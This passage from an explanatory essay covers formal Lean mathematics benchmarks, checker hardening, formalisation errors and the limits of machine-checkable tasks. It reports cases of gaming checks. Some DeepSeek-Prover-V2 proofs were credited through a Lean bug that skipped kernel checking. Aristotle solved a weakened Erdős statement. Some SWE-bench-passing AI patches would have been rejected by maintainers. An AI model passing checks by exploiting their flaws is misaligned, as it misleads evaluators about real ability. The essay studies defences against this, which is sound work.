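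The checking software also needs protection against cheating. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let the `apply?` command report success without a proof that the kernel had checked. At least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. FrontierMath Erdős uses a stricter tool called Comparator, which requires the submitted theorem and every definition behind it to match the trusted copy exactly, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

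Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two and the other models none. The benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a large release of proofs from OpenAI. To avoid contamination, anyone comparing newer models will have to use the conjectures that were still open when those models' training data ended.

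### Errors of formalisation

The kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the Lean statement, but it doesn't check whether that statement means what the mathematician intended, and small differences are easy to miss. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. If someone translates "(*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a*" using natural numbers, the statement is false, because the left side is 3 when *a* = 2 and *b* = 3. No model can prove it, which lowers scores. The same mistake makes "*a* − *b* is never negative" trivially true, so any model can prove it, which raises scores.

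miniF2F is a widely used set of 488 problems from school competitions and textbooks, each given in English and in a formal language. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found discrepancies between the two versions of more than half the problems, and corrected over 300 of the formal statements, which were written in Lean. Sixteen statements (3%) were unprovable. Far more were too easy, with 88 listed as simplified and another 81 as excessively simplified, together 35% of the benchmark. These statements often left out part of the problem, added a helpful assumption or set an easier goal.

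Correcting the statements therefore lowered scores overall. The prover Goedel-V2's score fell from 82.0% to 74.2% on the test half of the benchmark, even though it could now solve 9 of the 16 problems that had been impossible. Ammanamanchi and colleagues instead saw scores rise when they repaired 20 statements from four datasets whose faults had been proved by machine. One prover solved three of the corrected versions and another solved two, though neither had solved any of the originals.

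Careful experts make these mistakes too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) presents Lean versions of the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading journal, which the team spent ten months writing. They reviewed every statement in depth, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit them. The audit found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalisations (22%), and the team fixed them before release.

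In seven other cases the audit found that the published theorem was false as written, usually because it left out a trivial assumption. One theorem gives an upper limit that includes the logarithm of a quantity ℓ. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm makes the limit 0, but the number it is supposed to limit is positive. A mathematician reading the paper would assume that ℓ is at least 2 without noticing the gap. A benchmark builder who copied the statement exactly would have created a defective item.

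Of the 68 statements in FrontierMath Erdős, 50 come from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains and describes in *Formal Conjectures* (2026). An AI system wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Browning and colleagues count 511 merged corrections in the library by 2 October 2026, when it held 3,604 formalised statements, or about one correction for every seven statements. The share of statements with errors could be higher or lower, because some may have needed several corrections and others may still be wrong. The error rate in FrontierMath Erdős is probably well below the 22% that Browning and colleagues found before their corrections, since many of Erdős's problems can be stated in a line or two. Bloom also knows these problems better than almost anyone, though Browning's team knew their material too.

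The best defences resemble the checks for coding tasks. The library's maintainers encourage contributors to prove simple facts about every new definition, and the library now contains 2,144 such test statements. For example, a test could expose a definition of "prime" that wrongly included 1. The maintainers also run automated provers across the library, and when they inspect the results, they mostly find faulty statements. A surprisingly easy proof is a warning sign that the statement is wrong, just as a mismatch between a strong model's answer and the answer key is a warning sign that the key is wrong.

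People can disagree about what such a proof shows. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the AI system Aristotle solved Erdős problem 124 by exploiting a weaker version than Erdős intended. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the statement contained an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it.

Language models can also compare the formal and informal versions, but results so far are mixed. On 92 problems from several benchmarks, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct. Ospanov and colleagues asked an AI judge to assess the Herald system's translations of miniF2F problems. The judge approved about 97% of them, while human experts approved about 66%. Part of this gap may arise because the experts read only the first translation that compiled, out of up to 128 that Herald produced per problem. The newer models that audited Browning's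 statements were useful, but that team doesn't report how many false alarms it had to dismiss.

OpenAI's October 2026 release covered 372 open problems at once, so checking that formal statements match the original problems is becoming the slow step. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs, and that four days later nobody had yet confirmed that the statements matched. Some statements are quick to check. One major result, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, has a nine-line statement that uses the standard library's own definition of the function. A theorem that needs pages of new definitions takes much longer.

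### What checkable tasks leave out

The main objection to all these methods is that they favour tasks a machine can check, which may not be the tasks people care about. Browning and colleagues considered all 207 eligible papers from about six years of the journal, but they started with the theorems that were easiest to state, which shows how uneven the coverage can be.

| Field | Papers | Main theorems stated in Lean |
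|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics | 13 | 8 (62%) |
| Number theory | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| Algebraic geometry | 54 | 8 (15%) |
| Partial differential equations | 29 | 2 (7%) |
| Lie groups | 16 | 0 |
| All fields | 207 | 50 (24%) |

For 30 of the papers, they judged that writing the necessary definitions would be a major research project. A model's score on the 50 theorems is therefore a much better guide to its ability in combinatorics than in geometry. FrontierMath Erdős is even narrower. Seven of its problems are about Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different.

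Even in a field that Lean covers well, a formal benchmark gives no credit for some valuable work. In the terms used earlier, the kernel is a sound test of the formal statement, but the benchmark as a whole is far from complete. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money while formalising it, perhaps because the library lacks a textbook result that the argument needs. A model also gets no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous unsolved problem, even though mathematicians might then consider the question closed. Nor does the benchmark require a model to choose a worthwhile question. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right lemma is often much harder than proving it.

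Human grading covers more of this but takes more work. In the second round of First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute unpublished problems they have already solved, 30 expert referees assessed 39 proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. Two or three referees read each proof and also judged its originality and explanation. The organisers have to repeat that effort for every new AI system, and referees can miss errors or disagree. FrontierMath Erdős can grade a thousand submissions without a mathematician reading any of them.

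The objection to relying on machine-checkable tasks is strongest when their scores are used to judge a broader ability. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, and better tests of behaviour would not have caught unreadable code. The objection is much weaker when a score is used for what it directly measures. For example, a verified proof of an open conjecture is valuable whether or not the model can do anything else.

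Formal methods can also widen what benchmarks measure. Nobody knows the solution to an open problem, so a benchmark can't store the answer. Before FrontierMath Erdős, benchmarks of open problems were mostly limited to questions whose answer is an object that can be checked. Lean's library is growing, but Browning and colleagues expect the missing fields to take a long time. In the meantime, a benchmark builder can measure what the automatic checks miss by having experts grade a random sample of the responses that passed. If the experts approve nearly all of them, the checkable part is a good substitute for the whole task, and if they approve only half, the builder knows roughly how far to discount the score.
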